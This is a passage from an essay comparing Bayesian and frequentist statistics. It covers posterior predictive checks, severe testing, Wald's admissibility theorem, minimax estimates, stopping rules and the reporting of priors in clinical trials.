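A posterior predictive check favours the model because it compares the data with simulations from the model after it has been fitted to the same data. The average weight of the babies is the clearest example. If the priors on a and b are flat, the fitted line passes through the average of the twenty weights. The simulated averages then scatter evenly around the real one, so the real average can never look surprising, however bad the model is.

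For other features of the data, the bias is only partial. Suppose there are no twins, and the analyst compares the average weight of the four babies born at 41 weeks with the simulated averages. She suspects a problem if the real average falls outside the middle 95% of the simulated ones. If the model is right, she should get a false alarm 5% of the time, but she gets one only about 0.01% of the time because those four babies helped determine the line.

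Suppose a faulty scale took half a kilogram off the weight of every baby born at 41 weeks. She would notice the fault only 1% of the time. If she instead fitted the line to the other sixteen babies and used it to predict the weights of these four, she would have the correct 5% rate of false alarms and would notice the fault 35% of the time.

According to *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026), the p-values from posterior predictive checks tend to cluster around one half even when the model is true. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) says that the checks therefore fail to detect wrong models. One remedy is to fit the model to part of the data and check it against the rest. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) reports that this gives calibrated p-values under standard conditions.

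Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge the dispute about these p-values but consider it secondary, since everyone in it agrees that analysts need a way to reject a model without having an alternative ready. In practice they prefer graphs to p-values. They also say that an unremarkable p-value is evidence for a model only if the check would probably have exposed a fault. Their argument works well for checks that a model fails. The light twin stood out even though he had helped to determine the line, so the analyst was right to take him seriously. But an analyst whose model passes has little reason to trust it unless she has worked out how likely the check was to catch the faults that worry her, and critics say Bayesians skip that kind of analysis.

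### Frequentist reasoning inside Bayesian practice

Mayo welcomes the checks but says they aren't Bayesian. She holds that a claim is warranted only so far as it has survived severe tests, meaning tests that would probably have exposed an error if there had been one. In *The Error Statistical Philosophy and The Practice of Bayesian Statistics*, Mayo (2012) agrees with Gelman and Shalizi's description of their method as "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models".

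The coin example supports her. Someone might toss a coin ten times and get seven heads, or toss it until the third tail and find that this takes ten tosses. Both experiments give the same likelihood for θ, so with the same prior they give the same posterior. Gelman and colleagues point out that predictive checks differ in such cases. Simulations of the first experiment always contain ten tosses, but if θ is 0.7, the number of tosses in simulations of the second averages ten, with a standard deviation of 4.8. To check the model, the Bayesian has to consider results that could have occurred but didn't, which are irrelevant to inference about θ under the likelihood principle.

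Mayo also objects to Gelman and Shalizi's claim that testing a model is deductive. A prediction always depends on several assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't reveal which of them is false. The weight of 1.6 kg could have meant that the line was wrong, that the errors weren't normal, that their standard deviation was more than 0.4 kg, or that a nurse had misread the scale. The check showed that something was wrong, and the analyst found the cause in the records.

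Gelman and Shalizi concede much of this. They admit to having oversimplified the philosophy, and say they still struggle to decide when a discrepancy is large enough to matter. In 2013 they thought it would be easy to program an artificial intelligence to do Bayesian inference, but asked how it would judge which discrepancies were important. The psychologist John Kruschke argued that the checks could be Bayesian, because interpreting a graph is itself a kind of inference. But Gelman regards his philosophy as essentially error-statistical, which is Mayo's name for her own approach, according to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's “Statistical Inference as Severe Testing”* (2019).

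If Mayo is right, Bayesians need frequentist reasoning to test their models, which supports the critics' demand for long-run checks. But this doesn't show that Bayesian practice is automatic, because analysts who borrow that reasoning still have to do it themselves.

### Efron's opposite complaint

In his 1986 article *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, Efron argued that Bayesian methods require a great deal of thought about each problem and that frequentist methods are easier to apply. Critics now make the opposite complaint, that Bayesians think too little.

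Both complaints can be fair, because Markov chain Monte Carlo came into general use between them and took over most of the mathematical work. In a note for a reprint of Efron's article, Wasserman (2008) wrote that Bayesian applications were now abundant but that frequentist thinking still dominated statistics "for all the reasons given in Efron's article".

Gelman declined to answer Efron's complaint by saying that thinking about the problem is a good thing, which he called the snappy answer. He admitted that he and his colleagues use default methods all the time, and argued only that Bayesian defaults perform as well as classical ones or better. In *Bayesian workflow*, he and his colleagues also write that almost every analysis starts from a model that someone has used before.

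Frequentist methods are also easy to misuse because they are easy to apply. The usual example is the significance test, in which a researcher tests whether an effect is zero and reports it as real if the estimate is more than about two standard errors away. The paper on attractive parents did this, and its estimate passed at 2.44 standard errors from zero. But the test compared the top of five levels of attractiveness with the other four combined. A regression using all five levels gave an estimate of 3.0 points with a standard error of 2.7, which would have failed the test.

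With a standard error of 3.3 points, an estimate has to be at least 6.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true difference is 0.2 points, about one study in twenty will reach significance, and all of those will exaggerate the difference at least thirtyfold. The researcher could have worked this out before looking at the data, without a prior. The default Bayesian analysis with a flat prior would have led to the same mistake.

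Many researchers also misunderstand what the test means. In 2002 the psychologists Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss showed people at six German universities a significant result with six statements about it, all of them false. Of the 30 who taught statistical methods, 80% accepted at least one statement as true, as did 90% of the 39 other research psychologists. One statement was that the result gave the probability that there was no effect, a probability only a Bayesian analysis can provide. The inventor of a frequentist procedure may have analysed the problem carefully, but people can use the procedure without understanding that analysis.

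### What published Bayesian analyses report

The best recent evidence on Bayesian practice comes from medicine. *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials* (Turner, Tweed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 large trials, published between 2019 and 2024, that were meant to influence treatment and used Bayesian methods for their main result. Ten did not describe their priors clearly enough for a reader to tell whether any were informative. Of the other 59, 75% used vague or weakly informative priors for every parameter and rarely justified them. The remaining 15 used at least one informative prior, and only four of these also reported results with a different prior.

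Researchers gave reasons for using Bayesian methods in 57 of the trials. The most common, in 28 trials, was to make direct probability statements, such as the probability that one treatment is better than another. They mentioned using outside information in only nine trials and gave computational reasons in another seven, in some of which the planned frequentist analysis had failed to run properly. Gelman criticised direct probability statements based on vague priors in his example of five-to-one odds, although the problem is smaller in a large trial with a precise estimate.

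Vague priors may need little defence when there are plenty of data. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 trials at an earlier stage of testing, where the prior matters more. All of them used evidence from previous trials or from other groups of patients in the same trial, and gave it less weight in case it didn't match.

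| What the trials reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Justified the prior | 27 of 37 |
| Specified the prior | 21 of 37 |
| Tested how far the results depended on the prior | 11 of 37 |
| Explained a fixed weight given to outside evidence | 4 of 12 |
| Used a prior predictive check to compare outside evidence with new data | 1 of 23 |

These counts measure only what researchers reported, and some researchers may have run checks they left out of their papers. The counts also come only from clinical trials, so they are weak evidence about hospital statisticians or political scientists. Even so, they fit the critics' description better than Gelman's. Most of these researchers justified their priors, but fewer than a third showed what would happen if those priors were wrong.

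The heart trial BIOSTEMI, one of Turner and colleagues' case studies, did show how much the earlier data in its prior contributed. It compared two kinds of stent, a tube that holds an artery open, in patients who had had a heart attack. The investigators gave an earlier trial of the same stents half of the prior's weight and let that weight fall if the new results disagreed. The failure rate with the newer stent was 0.58 times the rate with the older one (95% credible interval 0.40 to 0.84). When they repeated the analysis with vague priors, the ratio was 0.62 (0.40 to 0.96). Using the earlier trial also reduced the number of patients they needed in each group from 1,111 to 625.

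## Whether the difference is one of attitude

A frequentist could have reached much the same estimate as the BIOSTEMI investigators by pooling the two trials and giving the earlier one less weight. Gelman tells a story about such cases in *An economist wrote in*, a blog post on why anyone would choose Bayesian hierarchical models over frequentist ones. In the story, Ms. Bayesian has an evil twin who distrusts Bayesian methods but copies everything Ms. Bayesian does. Where Ms. Bayesian talks about priors, the twin talks about regularisers, penalties that pull an estimate towards zero or some other plausible value.

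For the study that estimated an effect as 1 with a standard error of 1, Ms. Bayesian uses a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 and gets a posterior mean of 0.2. Her twin chooses the μ that minimises (1 − μ)² + 4μ², where the second term is the penalty, and also gets 0.2. Gelman thinks the twin may have more trouble defending her choices, because she can't refer to a model of how effects arise. But she can point out that multiplying the estimate by 0.2 gives a smaller average squared error than leaving it alone whenever the true effect lies between −1.22 and 1.22. Most effects in epidemiology lie in that range, and both women rely on this.

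Gelman's March 2026 post, *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, gives a general version of this view, which he credits to Donald Rubin. Statisticians can use frequentist methods to evaluate Bayesian inferences, as in calibrated Bayes, and they can also take a non-Bayesian estimate and ask which prior would have led to it. On this view, the two schools do not disagree about method and differ only in which question they tend to ask first.

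### Wald's complete class theorem

A theorem by Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, makes the overlap look almost complete. A procedure's risk at a given parameter value is its average loss over repeated data sets. One procedure dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one parameter value. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it.

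Suppose a coin is either fair or has a 70% chance of heads, and someone must decide which after ten tosses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of error.

| Rule | Error if the coin is fair | Error if heads has a 70% chance | Prior probability of a fair coin that makes the rule best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "biased" after at least 4 heads in the first 5 tosses | 18.8% | 47.2% | none |
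| Say "biased" after at least 7 heads in 10 | 17.2% | 35.0% | 49% to 69% |
| Say "biased" after at least 8 heads in 10 | 5.5% | 61.7% | 69% to 84% |
| Always say "fair" | 0% | 100% | 97% or more |

The rule that ignores the last five tosses does worse than the seven-heads rule for both coins, so it is inadmissible, and no prior would lead a Bayesian to choose it. Each of the other rules is best for someone with a suitable prior.

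*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a geometric reason for this. Each rule can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two error rates. A person can reach any point on the straight line between two rules by choosing between them at random, so the set of possible points has no dents. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of the set, where a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the prior probabilities of the two coins.

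According to Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, every admissible procedure is Bayesian for some prior if there are finitely many parameter values and the loss is finite. Conversely, every Bayesian procedure is admissible if its prior gives some probability to each value. With infinitely many values, the first result needs further assumptions, chiefly that the parameter space is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and that the risk varies smoothly enough. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, called his conditions weak. Without such assumptions, an admissible procedure may be only a limit of Bayesian ones, or may correspond to an improper prior, such as a flat prior on the whole number line.

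### Being Bayesian for some prior

The proportion of heads, x/10, is an admissible estimate of θ under squared error, and θ lies between 0 and 1, so by the theorem some prior must lead to it. One such prior gives probability ½ to a coin that always lands heads and ½ to a coin that always lands tails. A person with this prior expects ten heads or none, and x/10 is exactly right in both cases. She thinks every other result is impossible, so her prior does not restrict what she should estimate after seven heads.

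The same prior therefore justifies a ridiculous rule, which gives x/10 after no heads or ten heads and 1 − x/10 otherwise, so that nine heads give an estimate of 0.1. This rule is worse than x/10 for every coin except a fair one and those that always land heads or always land tails. A Bayesian procedure can be inadmissible, as *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) points out.

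The odd prior for x/10 is an instance of a general rule. Under squared error, an unbiased estimate can be the posterior mean for a proper prior only if that prior makes the estimate certain to be exactly right. A measurement with normal error is never certain to be exactly right, so it is not the posterior mean for any proper prior, only the limit of posterior means from wider and wider priors.

Such limits can be bad procedures. *Statistical Decision Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Bath, covers Stein's discovery about estimating three or more means together. If 100 observations, one for each mean, have variance 1, using them as the estimates gives an average total squared error of 100. Stein's alternative multiplies them all by 1 − 98/S, where S is the sum of their squares. Its average total squared error is 2 if every true mean is zero and about 51 if the squared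 means add up to 100. This error is below 100 whatever the means are, so the raw observations are inadmissible.

Knowing that a procedure is inadmissible doesn't tell anyone what to use instead. According to the lecture notes, an admissible rule need not dominate an inadmissible one. In the table, for example, always saying "fair" is admissible, but few people would prefer it to the inadmissible rule based on five tosses. Similarly, estimating θ as 0.7 for every coin without looking at the tosses is admissible, because no other rule has zero error when θ is 0.7.

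In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt makes this his main reply to the theorem. He compares admissible procedures to local optima, many of them terrible, and says he would rather have a procedure that is close to the best one overall, even if it isn't a local optimum. He credits frequentists with criteria for choosing a procedure, such as minimax, which makes the worst-case risk as small as possible.

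Under squared error, the minimax estimate of a coin's probability of heads after x heads in n tosses is (x + √n/2)/(n + √n). With ten tosses, its average squared error is 0.0144 for every coin, while that of x/10 reaches 0.025 for a fair one. The minimax estimate is also the posterior mean for a Beta(1.58, 1.58) prior, consistent with Wald's theorem, but this prior follows from the minimax criterion. With a hundred tosses the prior becomes Beta(5, 5), so it doesn't represent anyone's opinion of the coin, which wouldn't depend on the number of tosses planned.

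Minimax is also a choice, and not always a good one. With a hundred tosses, the plain proportion has a smaller error than the minimax estimate when θ is below 0.29 or above 0.71. In the comments on his March 2026 post, Gelman says he doesn't care about minimax analysis at all, but he does care how his methods perform for parameter values he considers reasonable.

### Advice, recipe or background theory

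Frequentism and Bayesianism may not be the same kind of thing. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on LessWrong, one participant defends frequentism as the practice of taking an algorithm that computes something from data and studying its properties. The other answers that this is "an exhortation and not a proposition". A person can follow the advice whatever she believes about probability, so a Bayesian has no reason to refuse it. The defender concedes that Bayesians have an advantage, because they can get a new method for each new model by computing the posterior, while frequentists have to invent each method separately.

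In their joint closing statement, they credit frequentism with describing the performance of algorithms people can actually run, and they limit strict Bayesian reasoning to cases where computation is unlimited. The critic of frequentism still objects that p-values and confidence intervals condition in the wrong direction, giving the probability of data when scientists want the probability of a hypothesis.

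Radford Neal, who developed Bayesian methods for neural networks, described in the comments a more laborious recipe, close to Gelman's workflow, in which the analyst can also try to prove what her prior implies. He gave the example of a neural network, a flexible function built from many simple adjustable units. If the priors on its weights are independent and have finite variance, a network with infinitely many units becomes a much simpler model whose units learn no useful features of the input. Priors with infinite variance avoid this. An analyst who only computed the posterior would not discover the problem.

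Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, defends Bayesianism on other grounds in the comments on Steinhardt's essay. He says it is a background theory of knowledge, which critics mistake for a toolbox. In his view, when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation for its success. He would count it as a serious failure if Bayesian rules gave wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior. Steinhardt replies that he once thought the same, but slowly came to believe that other approaches to problems were more productive. He adds that a tool can be extremely useful without deserving to be a universal standard.

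Yudkowsky's test assumes what is most in dispute, that the Bayesian has a prior matching the frequencies in the world. Given that prior, Bayes' theorem gives the right answer by elementary probability, and frequentists agree, as they do about the twins. Frequentists and Bayesians disagree about what to do when nobody has such a prior.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the idea of a Bayesian explanation itself. One of its examples is least squares, the usual way of fitting a line to data. Least-squares estimates are unbiased, so no proper prior leads to them exactly, and statisticians justify them by theorems about their accuracy. A very wide prior gives nearly the same estimates, but the post argues that it is odd to treat an exact result as an approximation to the Bayesian one. It also argues that someone can find a Bayesian account of almost any algorithm,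 however wrong, and the upside-down rule for the coin supports this. If good and bad rules both have Bayesian explanations, having one doesn't make a rule good. Yudkowsky could answer that a sensible prior would rule out the bad rules, but that prior would need a justification that Wald's theorem doesn't provide.

### Nine heads and three tails

For some questions, frequentists and Bayesians calculate different numbers from the same data, and changing the vocabulary doesn't reconcile them. Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times, gets nine heads, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads. A frequentist may calculate a p-value, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this favourable to heads.

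If she had planned to toss the coin twelve times, such a result means nine or more heads in twelve, which has probability (220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4,096 = 0.073. If she had planned to stop at the third tail, it means that the third tail takes at least twelve tosses, so the first eleven contain at most two tails, which has probability (1 + 11 + 55)/2,048 = 0.033. At the usual 5% threshold, the evidence against a fair coin is significant only in the second case.

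The likelihoods are 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the first plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the second. The constants cancel in Bayes' theorem, so a flat prior gives Beta(10, 4) for both plans and a 95.4% probability that the coin favours heads. The Bath lecture notes prove that Bayesian decisions always obey the likelihood principle. The principle also applied to the survey where the testing probabilities dropped out.

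It seems absurd to a Bayesian that evidence about a coin should depend on when someone intended to stop flipping it. The intention matters to a frequentist because it determines how often the method gives a wrong answer. A researcher who tests a useless treatment after each of ten equal batches of patients, and stops as soon as the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, will report an effect in about 19% of trials. A Bayesian who uses a flat prior and stops when her 95% credible interval excludes zero will make exactly the same mistakes.

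A Bayesian with a proper prior has a better answer. If the true effects of many treatments follow her prior, her stated probabilities are right on average under any such stopping rule, because Bayes' theorem applies to each data set separately. This calibration is an average over the prior, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular treatment whose effect is zero. It also doesn't help someone who uses a flat prior, since no collection of real effects could follow one.

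### Two investigators with the same data

Medical researchers face this problem whenever a trial can stop early. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation of an adaptive design* (Kristensen and Parner, 2025) gives a small example. Investigator A always collects ten observations. Investigator B looks at the average of the first five and stops if it is above 1. In the simulated data, where the true mean was 2 and the standard deviation was 2, the first five observations averaged 0.77. B therefore continued, and both investigators had the same ten observations, averaging 0.88.

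B's design biases the sample average. When the true mean is 2, she stops early in 87% of trials. The average has a bias of +0.22 in those trials and −0.72 in the trials that continue. Kristensen and Parner give a corrected estimate of 1.2 for B, while a frequentist A would report 0.88. If A and B are both Bayesians with a normal prior (mean 1, standard deviation 2), they each report 0.89.

A's average would also be too low, by 0.72 on average, if we considered only her trials in which the first five observations averaged below 1. Nobody would group her trials that way, because the number 1 plays no part in her plan. The frequentist disagreement between A and B therefore depends on which repetitions are relevant, as it did for the experimenter with two instruments.

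Kristensen and Parner also give two conditions under which a Bayesian may ignore the design. The decision to continue must depend on the unknown effect only through the data already recorded, and the plan must not alter how later outcomes arise. A researcher would break the first condition if she collected all the data and then discarded everything after the point where the running average was highest. If she did this with a fair coin, half of her reports would contain only heads, and a Bayesian who treated them as ordinary tosses would be badly misled.

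Kristensen and Parner then question whether A and B can share a prior. Senn had argued that two Bayesians with the same prior knowledge should design the same trial, so they treat B's stopping threshold as an unknown with a prior centred half a unit below the true effect, give or take 0.1. B continued the trial after seeing an average of 0.77, so the threshold was probably above 0.77 and the effect above about 1.27. Her posterior mean rises to 1.62, while A's stays at 0.89.

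This shows that a Bayesian posterior can respond to the design if the prior links the design to the effect. But the example is hard to accept as a model of a real trial, because it assumes that whoever set the threshold knew the effect to within about 0.1, when the prior for the effect has a standard deviation of 2. B also knows that her threshold was 1. If she puts that number into the same prior, her posterior mean is about 1.48, and an investigator who knew the threshold but never intended to stop would get the same answer. The information comes from the choice of threshold, and the stopping rule again has no effect on the posterior. This objection doesn't undermine Kristensen and Parner's practical suggestion that researchers who ask clinicians for a prior on the effect could also ask at what result they would stop, and see whether the answers are related.

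### Attitude, purpose and principle

Some of these disagreements are about attitude. Calling 4μ² a penalty or the result of a prior doesn't change the calculation, and neither does calling one of them subjective. Gelman and Hennig want to replace the words "objective" and "subjective" with a list of virtues. Transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality would replace objectivity, and awareness of multiple perspectives and of context would replace subjectivity. An analyst who sets some quantity to 2.5 should explain how that choice serves the aim of the research, rather than defend it as her belief. Ms. Bayesian and her twin would have to do the same.

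Other disagreements come from different purposes. A commenter on Gelman's March 2026 post asked how a frequentist would find the probability that the next crewed flight around the moon would bring its crew home alive. Another commenter, Ram, proposed collecting comparable past events, fitting a regression to predict their outcomes and checking its predictions. The first commenter wondered which launches were comparable and thought choosing them was at least as subjective as choosing a prior. Someone deciding whether to board the spacecraft needs a probability for that flight, while a drug regulator judging hundreds of trials has more use for a method with a known error rate.

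Hennig (2020), in *Frequentism-as-model*, builds a pluralist position on this difference. In his view, the same statistician can be a frequentist when analysing a randomised drug trial and treat probability as a degree of belief when judging whether an accused person committed murder. Within a single analysis, though, she has to say which meaning she is using, or her probabilities mean nothing. For Hennig, using a frequentist model means temporarily thinking of the data as if a random process had produced them, without believing that one did.

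Hennig also distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. Tests and confidence intervals show which models are compatible with the data, and many can be compatible at once. A posterior divides a total probability of one among the models, so one model gains only if others lose. Hennig cites the statistician Laurie Davies's argument that this competition makes little sense when models are approximations. If a normal distribution with mean zero describes some data adequately, so does one with a mean of 0.0000000001, and neither should count against the other. Hennig prefers Bayesian reasoning when a prior can convincingly add valuable information. He grants that the data can seldom test such a prior, as with the prior for a single coin.

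Pluralism doesn't settle the disagreements of principle. One is whether a person may revise her whole model after seeing the data. Hennig imagines a sequence of 50 ones, 50 zeros, 50 ones and then 23 zeros. A strict Bayesian who started out certain that order is irrelevant has to ignore the pattern. With a flat prior on the chance of a one, she gives the next zero a probability of 74/175, or 42%, the same as if the digits had come in any other order. Hennig thinks the data should convince her that another zero is now more likely. She could have avoided the problem by giving patterned sequences some probability at the start, but she would have had to think of them first.

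Another is whether results that could have occurred but didn't are relevant to what the data show. The two p-values for the coin depend on such results and the posterior doesn't, so a statistician has to take a side or use each number for a different question. Gelman's post mentions a comparison by Martin Forster, Marco Novelli and Charlie Welch, who applied four frequentist and two Bayesian designs to a British trial that the pandemic had interrupted. All six designs favored the same treatment as the trial, but their recommendations about restarting recruitment differed, so they reached that conclusion with different amounts of information.

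The last disagreement of principle is over what a good evaluation requires. Gelman defines frequentism as any evaluation of a procedure that assumes a probability distribution for the data, including one that averages over likely parameter values. Bayesians are already frequentists by that definition, which is why he can call frequentist evaluation "the only game in town" for comparing methods. Ram defines it more narrowly, as concern for properties that hold at every parameter value. A Bayesian can accept Gelman's definition without conceding anything, so whether the schools differ only in attitude depends partly on whose definition we use.

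Under Ram's definition, Bayesianism and frequentism can conflict. He describes Bayesianism as restricting the route and frequentism as restricting the destination, and says that in some hard cases no Bayesian route leads to the destination a frequentist wants. Robins and Ritov's survey is close to such a case. A researcher who believed that the testing probabilities had nothing to do with the condition couldn't both keep her prior and have an estimate that converges whatever the truth is.
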